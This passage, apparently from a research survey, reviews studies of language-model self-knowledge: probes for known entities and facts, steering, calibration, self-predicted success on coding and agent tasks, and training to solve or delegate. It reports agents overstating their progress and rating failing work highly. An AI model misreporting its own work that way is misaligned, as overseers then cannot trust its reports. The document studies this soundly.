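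How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how far a probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common outcome. A probe for a Llama model kept 81% of this margin on average when tested on a new dataset. Probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than the constant guess there, even though Gemma's had done better than Qwen's on familiar data. These results are consistent with several signals that are each useful for certain kinds of question, and with a more general one in some models. They are hard to reconcile with one universal "I know this" signal.

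### Recognising a name and recalling a fact

One fairly general signal may be whether the model recognises the name in a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal with *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

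In the middle layers of Gemma 2 models, some directions were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. One "unknown" direction responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men". The same directions distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types tested. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" directions were more active and the "known" directions less active.

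A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer, though. It might know who directed a film but not who wrote its music. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B knew some facts but not others about 1,865 of their 3,669 entities, so they labelled individual facts. They counted a fact as known if most of the relevant tokens in the right answer were among the model's 500 most likely next tokens, and as forgotten if most were in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary.

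A linear probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 82%, against a baseline of 51%. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt barely reduced the accuracy, but adding other facts about the same entity reduced it to 65%. In Pythia, a family of models released at several sizes, the probe did no better than the baseline on the smallest model and 12 points better on the largest.

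The labels make this task easier than predicting whether the model will answer correctly. A fact counts as known even if the right token ranks 400th, though the model would almost certainly write something else, and the experiment excludes answers between the two bands. The baseline also didn't use the text of the question, so the probe may have learned that some kinds of fact are easier than others. Still, the experiment rightly tests whether the model can recall a particular fact, rather than whether it has heard of the name.

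### Errors that look like recall

A model can also be wrong about something it has read a lot about. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may say he was born there. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated such errors from errors that depend little on the subject's name. They blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error *associated* if this changed the predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise.

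They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers. For LLaMA-3-8B, probes on three kinds of internal signal scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.58 to 0.69 on associated ones. When they used the probability the model gave its own answer instead, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.49, which is chance. They argue that this happens because the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and a strong but false association produces much the same activity as a true one.

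This overlap with correct recall is the most serious objection to treating probes as detectors of truth, because an average score can hide it. Only 16% of LLaMA's errors in the dataset were associated. If a single probe scored 0.93 on the unassociated errors and 0.69 on the associated ones, its overall AUROC would still be about 0.89. But associated errors were more common for famous subjects, which people probably ask about more often. The best probe beat chance on associated errors, so the overlap is large but not complete.

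The same difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that led to such errors. The figure was only 33% when the training and the new questions both involved associated errors. A model that relied on these internal signals to decide when to answer would be least likely to decline the questions where its mistakes were most plausible.

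### Does the network use the signal?

A probe cannot show whether a network uses the information the probe finds, and sometimes the network's output does not reflect it. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), linear classifiers identified the right option from a model's activations more accurately than the model did. Other classifiers predicted the model's choice, often with over 90% accuracy, so the activations held both the right answer and the wrong one the model was about to give. Part of the first classifiers' advantage may have come from their training, which could teach them regularities in each benchmark that the model would not be expected to use.

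Researchers can test directly whether a model uses a direction in its activations by intervening on it. In *steering*, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model runs and see what changes. Ferrando and colleagues did this with 100 questions about unknown entities, using a version of Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned for chat. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every question, and it also made the model decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about the fictional Wilson Brown.

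Steering alone could mislead, because these additions were about twice the normal size of the activations and might have disrupted the model in some general way. The researchers therefore added random directions from the same dictionary for comparison. In another test, they changed the weights so that no part of the network could write to the "unknown" direction, and the model declined far fewer questions. This result is better evidence that the network normally uses the signal, because the test removed something the network produces itself.

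They also found part of the mechanism. Certain components in later layers retrieve facts about a name, and the "unknown" direction reduced their attention to that name. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, steering shifted its answer only slightly, so the signal affected its decision to decline much more clearly than its explicit report.

Confidence about a specific answer can affect behaviour too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model Gemma 3 27B could choose an answer or abstain. Steering it from low to high confidence reduced its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%.

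However, changing a model's confidence doesn't improve its knowledge. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) applies steering to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Moving the activations along a correctness direction changed the probability of the answer the model had chosen, but didn't make the right answer more likely.

An intervention can thus show that a signal causes hedging or refusal, but only how well the signal predicts success can show that it tracks competence. Even a signal that causes hedging and predicts success may not be about the model itself. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction in another Gemma model that predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.73, but it was also active on news reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The direction may represent the general idea that something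 is unknown, which the model applies to its own answers among other things.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so their success depends heavily on what happens after they read the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes on the question became less accurate as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.40 at the highest, although the model solved more problems. Training a model to reason does not seem to improve prediction at the start. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) compares reasoning models with similar models that lack this training, and finds that the reasoning models have no stronger linear signal of a problem's difficulty before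 they begin to write.

Researchers can instead probe the activations partway through the reasoning, and some report AUROC values above 0.9. According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), few of these experiments control for how hard each problem is. In most of them, a probe would do well if it only recognised hard problems and detected nothing about how the reasoning was going. The natural control is to compare a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem, since both are equally hard.

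*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) includes such a comparison, using models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. A probe on the activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated its answer, predicted whether that answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for surface features of the text. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Across different questions, another method that used only the visible text did about as well as the activations. But the activations still gave some indication of which of two answers to the same question was correct, which the question's difficulty cannot explain.

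## Can language models say what they are able to do?

Anyone can ask a model whether it will succeed at a task, whereas a probe needs access to the model's activations. Researchers have asked models whether they will succeed, or have succeeded, before, during and after many kinds of task, and compared the replies with the results. Without special training, models can usually predict partly which tasks they will succeed at, but most overestimate how many.

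### Predicting success before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. The models attempted the tasks in separate runs. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, so that no model could solve a task before giving its estimate.

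Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success. The exception was the Claude family, in which stronger models were steadily less overconfident and seemed to distinguish the tasks better. Even so, most Claude models were worse at distinguishing them than several of the Llama and GPT models.

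The same thing happens with longer tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested a large open model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer's terminal, such as repairing a code repository. The tasks came from an easier benchmark (TBLite) and a harder one (Terminal-Bench 2.1). Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. Overconfidence in the table is the average prediction minus the success rate, in percentage points.

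| Model | Success, TBLite | Overconfidence, TBLite | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

Adding the columns for TBLite gives average predictions of roughly 86%, 77% and 80%. The models' success rates spanned 31 points but their predictions only about 9, and the weakest model's average prediction was higher than the middle one's. On the harder benchmark, all three models' predictions were lower, but they fell by less than the success rates did. The predictions therefore reflected task difficulty to some extent, but hardly reflected each model's ability. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

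The Brier scores on TBLite were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Predicting each model's overall success rate for every task would have scored at most 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. All three models did worse, although they had not been given their success rates.

It is hard to say whether people are better than language models at judging their own abilities. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, the newest from 2025, with 36 people. Most models scored well below people in the two groups of tests that cover self-assessment, but those groups also include tests of other things, such as whether a model can recognise its own writing. In one self-assessment test, a model answered a hard question and then said whether it knew how to solve it. It scored a point for a right answer followed by "yes" or a wrong answer followed by "no". A model that always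 says "yes" gets a score equal to its accuracy, so this test partly measures knowledge of the subject.

### Acting on the estimate

Overconfidence does most harm when failure is costly. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned one dollar, a failure cost one dollar, and the model could decline. They chose the contracts so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. If a model accepts a fraction $a$ of the contracts it can fulfil and a fraction $b$ of those it can't, then

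$$\text{expected profit per contract} = \tfrac{1}{2}a - \tfrac{1}{2}b.$$

Accepting every contract earns nothing on average, as does declining every contract. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. To make a profit, a model must be able to tell the two kinds of contract apart and must actually decline some.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer contracts as its failures accumulated, about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at predicting which contracts it could fulfil.

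Even after eight contracts, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%, although half of the past attempts it could see had failed. The poor decisions came mainly from these estimates, because the models' choices were roughly rational given them. A risk-neutral decision-maker should accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success, so a model that puts nearly every chance above 50% should accept nearly every contract.

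### Judging work in progress

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models estimate their chance of success better as they work on a task. They gave ten models 500 software-repair tasks and asked for a new estimate after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after finishing than after their first action. The models that reasoned before acting were no better than the others.

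More recent models have similar problems. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on controlling a simulated character in furnished rooms. The 100 tasks ranged from simple gestures to household chores with several stages. Sometimes the simulator made an action fail, or undid an earlier result, without reporting an error, so the model had to notice the problem from what it could see.

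Before starting, the models generally expected almost complete success. Their forecasts of the final result became more accurate during the task but were usually still too high at the end. Their judgements of current progress got worse, and late in the tasks they overestimated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. The researchers suggest that progress is easy to judge early on, because usually nothing is done yet, and harder later, when a model has to check whether its latest action worked and whether its earlier results still hold.

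The models often missed losses. In one run, the character dropped a piece of bread, and the model inferred from the empty hand that the character had eaten it, even though the bread was in plain view on the floor. When a model wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, its predicted completion rose by 30.6 points on average and its forecasts became 27.3 points less accurate.

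The models' stated confidence was still informative. Forecasts made before starting a task had AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.87 across the eight models. Some of this accuracy in ranking tasks may come from recognising that chores are harder than gestures. A simple correction fitted to other tasks reduced every model's calibration error.

### Rating finished work

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked coding agents to rate their finished work from 0 to 100. The agents had to rebuild a program using its documentation and a compiled copy they could run, and hidden tests determined the true score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average, and their ratings had little correlation with the true scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, and several times gave a rating in the mid-90s to work that scored below 50%.

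Claude Opus 5, by contrast, usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86% on two runs that had scored 99.5% and 96.7%. This may reflect a habit of giving ratings in the 80s rather than better knowledge of its own work. Opus 5 scored 96.8% on these tasks, so such ratings would be too low for it, even though they would have been too high for an earlier model. On one especially hard program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

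Models also misjudge their speed, but they tend to underestimate it. The same researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 how long each of 222 tasks would take them. Sol's forecasts were too long 83% of the time, Astra's 66% and Fable's 63%. Forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 3.8 for Sol, 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable. But they grew roughly in proportion to the actual times, so the models could distinguish long tasks from short ones.

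After finishing a task, the models accurately estimated how long it had taken, as long as the transcript of their work contained timestamps or other clues. Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07 with the clues and 5.38 after the researchers removed them. Sol had apparently worked out the time from the transcript, which an outsider could also have done.

### Training a model to solve or delegate

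Prompting alone may not be enough to get good self-assessments. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose, before attempting a mathematics problem, between solving it themselves and delegating it to a stronger system. Every model they tried, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, chose to solve more problems than it got right. They then trained six smaller open models to make this choice, as follows:

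1. Sample five answers to each question from the original model, and label the question "solve" or "delegate" according to how many are right.
2. Train the model to predict the label from the question alone.
3. Sample five new answers from the trained model, label the questions again, and compare its choices with the new labels.

A mathematics problem was labelled "solve" if the model got it right at least once in five attempts, since a lucky guess is unlikely. The science questions were multiple-choice, so the researchers required three right answers. The mathematics rule is lenient because a model with probability $p$ of success on a single attempt gets the label with probability $1-(1-p)^5$. For $p = 0.2$ this is about 67%, so the label often means only that the model can sometimes solve the problem.

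The researchers scored the choices by *macro F1*. For each of the two choices, precision $P$ is the share of times the model was right to make it, and recall $R$ is the share of the questions with that label for which the model made it. Macro F1 is the average over the two choices of

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Because both choices count equally, a model gets little credit for choosing "solve" every time. Qwen3-4B, one of the six models, would have scored 0.43 on the mathematics problems by doing this. It actually scored 0.51 before training.

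The researchers compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce either the label alone or an explanation followed by the label. The model itself or a larger one wrote the explanation. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote an explanation and a choice, and received a reward of +1 if the choice matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

The reinforcement learning method compares 16 responses to the same question. A response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. If 12 of the 16 match, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each matching response then gets a weight of (1 − 0.5) / 0.87, or about 0.58, and each of the others gets about −1.73. Training makes responses with positive weights more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 responses make the same choice, they get the same reward and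 the model learns nothing from them. The Qwen models chose "solve" almost every time, so the researchers began with questions on which the 16 responses included both choices. Without this step, Qwen3-8B still chose "solve" on 484 of 490 test problems.

### When training changes the ability being judged

The same weights produce a model's answers and its assessment of them, so training the assessment can change the answers. Suppose a developer trains the history model to say that it can answer questions about Napoleon but not about the Hanseatic League. If the training also damages its knowledge of Napoleon, its self-assessment becomes false, even though it says exactly what it was trained to say. Yang and colleagues therefore measured each model's ability again after training.

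The table gives the results for mathematics. "Ability kept" is the accuracy after training as a percentage of the accuracy before.

| Training | Macro F1, Qwen3-4B | Ability kept, Qwen3-4B | Ability kept, average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on labels only | 0.41 | 13.3% | 33.7% |
| Fine-tuning on own explanations | 0.65 | 95.0% | 88.4% |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96.4% | 90.5% |
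| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 100.7% | 100.8% |

After label-only training, the two largest Qwen models kept 84% and 89% of their mathematical ability, while two OLMo2 models kept only 2% and 3%. When Qwen3-4B was trained this way on science questions, its choices agreed more and more with the original labels but less and less with its current ability, because its accuracy collapsed after the first pass through the data. With reinforcement learning, both kinds of agreement rose.

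The average could stay the same even if the model could solve different problems than before. After reinforcement learning, 4.5% of the labels had changed. The researchers estimated that repeating the measurement on an unchanged model would change 5.4% of them by chance, so they found no sign of such a shift.

Preserving the models' ability explains only part of reinforcement learning's advantage. The researchers tested gentler kinds of fine-tuning on two Qwen models. These trained only a small set of added weights, penalised departures from the original model, or mixed in practice at solving problems. In mathematics, these methods kept at least 90% of the models' ability, but their F1 scores were between 0.62 and 0.75, against 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning. Probes on the unchanged models scored 0.70 and 0.71.

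### What the trained models had learned

A model can choose to solve about as many problems as it is able to solve but misjudge which ones those are. After fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems and was able to solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its choices were right, fewer than if it had always chosen "solve". After reinforcement learning, 87.8% were right.

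The mathematics problems came from three sources, ranging from school exercises to a difficult competition, so a model could also do well by recognising the source. Yang and colleagues tested this by shuffling each model's choices among problems from the same source. This reduced F1 by 3 to 10 points, so the models had learned something about individual problems, but recognising the source would account for most of their scores.

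Two trained Qwen models had also learned something specific to themselves. On 722 programming problems, the researchers compared the models' choices with their own success rates and with those of an unrelated model, OLMoE. The choices still correlated with the Qwen models' own success after the researchers controlled for OLMoE's (0.22 to 0.32). They correlated much more weakly with OLMoE's success when the researchers controlled for the Qwen models' own (0.04 to 0.09). However, a single other model gives only a rough measure of how hard a problem is in general.

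The Qwen models had trained only on mathematics or science, so the programming problems also tested transfer. The best F1 scores on these problems were 0.64 and 0.63, compared with 0.36 and 0.41 before training. Transfer between mathematics and science was less even. Qwen3-4B scored 0.78 on mathematics after training on science, but only 0.51 on science after training on mathematics.

For some purposes, a simpler method is to sample several answers and check whether they agree. With five answers from the untrained Qwen3-4B, agreement scored 0.78 on mathematics, almost as high as the trained model's 0.80. On science it scored 0.75, well above the trained model's 0.64. But this method requires five full solutions, while the trained model needed only about 150 tokens to make its choice in mathematics.

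The researchers also let the trained models delegate mathematics problems to a much larger Qwen model. Qwen3-4B alone got 69% of the problems right, and the larger model alone got 86%. When Qwen3-4B delegated 73 of the 490 problems, the two together got 80% right, compared with 72% when the same number of problems were delegated at random. Delegating 96 problems raised the score of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 60% to 73%.

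### Rewarding honest probabilities

A choice between solving and delegating says little about how sure a model is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a probability with each answer. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This makes guessing free, because a wrong answer earns no less than an admission of ignorance. Damani and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

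$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. With probability $p$ the reward is $1-(1-q)^2$, and otherwise it is $-q^2$. The expected reward is therefore

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model gets the highest average score by stating the true probability. If $p$ is 0.7, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average, while stating 100% or 40% scores 0.40. A model that states the true probability scores $p^2$ on average, which grows with $p$, so it scores highest when it also gives the answer most likely to be right.

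Some scoring rules that favour honesty lack this second property. The logarithmic score adds $\log q$ to the reward for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 + log 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. It could score 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The Brier penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1, the value of a right answer.

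This reward also accounts for changes in the model's ability during training. Yang and colleagues used fixed labels from the original model, but here each reward depends on the answer the model has just given, so its confidence has to track its current ability.

Damani and colleagues tested the method on a model with 7 billion weights, using questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. The new reward gave nearly the same accuracy, 62.1%, but reduced the calibration error to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. However, they had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model could have learned to lower its confidence when information was missing, which requires little knowledge of its own abilities.

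This objection applies less to the results on six other datasets, where the ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after training with the new reward. The model trained with the new reward was still noticeably miscalibrated on unfamiliar questions, but ordinary training had made calibration worse.

The researchers also trained a separate network to predict whether the ordinarily trained model's answers were right. On the original kind of question, it did nearly as well as the model trained to state its own confidence, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On the other datasets, the difference in AUROC was larger: 0.58 for the separate network and 0.68 for the self-assessing model. The two judged answers from different models, so the comparison does not directly test privileged access.

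## Does a model judge its own competence better than another model does?

A direct test of privileged access keeps the target model fixed and changes only the predictor. Researchers train the history model to predict whether it will answer a question correctly, then train a different model to predict the history model's results, using the same questions and marks. If the history model predicts its own results better, it may be using information that the other model lacks.

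The history model might also be better at predicting any model's results. So researchers usually take two models, train each to predict both, and compare the average score when the models predict themselves with the average when they predict each other. Each average includes each model once as predictor and once as target, so a difference in general ability largely cancels out.

### Swapping the predictor

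In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two open models with the same number of layers and the same width. Both answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large exam covering many subjects, and a third model marked their responses against the answer key. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 marked examples to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether a named model was right. They used the probability of "yes" as the prediction and tested it on about 3,500 other questions.

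In one version, the predictor saw the target's response as well as the question. In the other, it saw only the question.

| Target | Predictor | AUROC, response shown | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.838 | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.784 | 82.8% | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.788 | 77.6% | 0.747 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.875 | 78.2% | 0.753 |

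When the response was visible, Qwen was the better predictor for both targets. It is also the stronger model, scoring 83.5% on MMLU against Llama's 78.3%. As with P(True), a predictor that sees the response can grade it, so this version mostly measures knowledge of the subject. Qwen was better at judging whether Llama's responses were correct than whether its own were. This makes sense because a model with a false belief tends to give the wrong answer and then grade it as correct.

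A second model can help detect errors without any access to the model that answered. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read an answer and measured how low a probability it assigned to the words. On MMLU, this measure predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. But when Qwen2.5-7B answered trivia questions from memory, its own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for the measure from Llama-3-8B, a model of similar size.

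Hiding the response prevents the predictor from grading it. The two predictors were then almost equally accurate on Llama's results, at 77.6% and 78.2%. These accuracies are not very informative, because predicting "yes" for every question would have scored about 78.3%. AUROC, a more informative measure, shows no self-prediction advantage for Llama but an advantage of 0.031 for Qwen. The average AUROC was 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for predicting the other model.

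In two pairs of smaller models, self-prediction also scored higher, by 0.009 and 0.005. However, Xiao and colleagues report scores of both 0.719 and 0.730 for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself from the question alone, so repeating a run can change the score by about as much as these differences. They also tested five small models without fine-tuning, in case fine-tuning had hidden some self-knowledge. On average, the models scored 0.685 when predicting themselves and 0.694 when predicting the others. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for each of the five targets.

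Tests of whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than their correctness, have given mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) and Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen and Llama models did not consistently predict their own behaviour better than other models did.

### A predictor trained on eight models' records

If a model has little advantage in predicting its own correctness, one predictor could work for many models. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the graded responses of eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and included the name of the answering model in each prompt. They call the result a *generalized correctness model*. For comparison, they trained eight copies of Qwen3-8B, each on the graded responses of only one of the eight models.

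On MMLU, the general predictor had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.825 for the separate copies, and it scored higher for all eight targets. For Qwen3-8B, itself one of the targets, training on all eight records instead of only its own raised the AUROC for its own answers from 0.835 to 0.867. The general predictor has about a ninth as many weights as Llama3-70B, but it judged Llama3-70B's responses better than Llama3-70B did after training on its own record (0.849 against 0.788).

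It also worked on models outside its training data. For Phi-3-mini, it scored 0.876, while a copy trained on Phi-3-mini's own record scored 0.853. For Qwen3-32B, it scored the same as a copy trained on Qwen3-32B's own record.

The general predictor saw eight times as many examples as each separate copy, which might explain its lead. But when the researchers let both kinds train for as long as it helped, the general one still led by 0.912 to 0.894 on Llama3.1-8B's answers. They also varied what the predictors saw about this target:

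| Information shown | AUROC, trained on one record | AUROC, trained on eight records |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

Each addition helped, including the full response, whose wording can reveal doubt that the letter alone cannot. The name of the answering model mattered much less. Removing it from the version that showed the letter lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. The predictor had apparently learned mostly which questions are hard for language models and which answers look wrong, which explains why it could judge unfamiliar models.

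The predictor adapted less well to unfamiliar questions. After training on MMLU, it ranked answers to TriviaQA questions as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (0.896 and 0.895), but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained predictor. Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031. Training on both datasets from the start improved the ranking on each but made calibration on TriviaQA slightly worse.

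### When models succeed on the same questions

A test on all questions can also miss a model's privileged knowledge of its own competence. Ashuach and colleagues found that three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A predictor can use this overlap to predict whether the target model will be right without any information about that model.

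Suppose the history model and a rival each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their marks match on 800:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| History model right | 600 | 100 |
| History model wrong | 100 | 200 |

A predictor that simply copies the rival's marks is right about the history model on 800 questions. It says "yes" for 600 of the 700 questions the history model gets right and for 100 of the 300 it gets wrong, so

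$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{600}{700} - \tfrac{100}{300}\right) \approx 0.76.$$

Many probes on a model's own activations do no better than this predictor. But on the 200 questions where the marks differ, the predictor is always wrong, so its AUROC is zero.

Suppose each model has an internal signal that shows whether it is recalling an answer. The history model's signal directly predicts whether that model will answer correctly. The rival's signal predicts this indirectly, because the two models usually get the same questions right. Probes on the two models could then score about the same, and a researcher might conclude that neither has private information when both do.

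The overlap depends on how often the models fail and how closely their failures go together. If they fail on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the questions, and the correlation between their failures is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If the two models in the example failed independently, both would fail on 9% of questions and their marks would match on 58%. In fact, both fail on 20% and their marks match on 80%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52.

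Choosing a second model from another developer may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied the same formula to pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

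The overlap also seems to grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that similarity rises with capability, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If so, tests on all questions would be even less likely to reveal private information in stronger models.

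### Testing where the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues describe a model's activations $\mathbf{h}$ after it reads a question as a combination of two components:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{z}_{\text{public}} \oplus \mathbf{z}_{\text{private}}.$$

The public component holds features that any model could get from the question, such as its topic and the names it mentions. The private component holds states specific to this model that predict whether it will answer correctly, such as whether it has retrieved a memory.

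To look for a private component, they trained linear probes on activations at the end of the question to predict whether a target model's answer would be marked correct. A *self-probe* reads the target's own activations, and an *external probe* reads another model's. They trained both on all kinds of questions, then scored them separately on the *disagreement subset*, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

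They deliberately did not retrain the probes on this subset, where the target is right exactly when the other model is wrong. An external probe trained on it could learn to detect the other model's success and predict the opposite for the target.

Self-probes had no general advantage on the full test sets. Gemma-2-9B's self-probe beat the external probes on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best external source for predicting the other models, so they may simply represent questions better. On the disagreement subsets, self-probes did better for all three models on all three factual datasets but had no advantage on the two mathematics datasets.

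The advantage of about 5% that the paper reports is not five points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}.$$

In a version of the analysis that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, Gemma's self-probe led the best external probe by 0.034 on TriviaQA, or 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score. These figures imply scores, averaged over layers, of roughly 0.50 for the best external probe and 0.53 for the self-probe, so even the self-probe was only slightly better than chance. In this version, the self-probe's lead remained significant for all four models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but for only one on Mintaka, the third factual dataset.

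The lead also depended on depth. On factual questions, it was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive between about 25% and 40% of the way through the network, and grew in later layers. In mathematics, the lead was not consistent at any depth, and the external probes were usually better on the school-level problems of GSM1K.

### Could the choice of questions create the advantage?

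Questions on which models disagree are unusual because they tend to lie near the limits of what the models know. Self-probes might handle such questions better for reasons unrelated to private knowledge. The result would then be an effect of *distribution shift*, a difference between the training and test questions. Ashuach and colleagues reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe about equally, but the external probes' performance fell more.

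That reply is not decisive, because a shift may not affect both equally. The mathematics results are better evidence. If unusual questions gave a general benefit, it should have appeared on the mathematics problems, which the researchers selected in the same way, and in the early layers on factual questions. The researchers found no advantage in either case.

During training, an external probe can learn to rely on signs that the other model will succeed, because these usually predict the target's success too. In the disagreement subset, however, one model always succeeds where the other fails, so these signs mislead the probe. Part of the self-probe's lead may therefore come from how the questions were selected.

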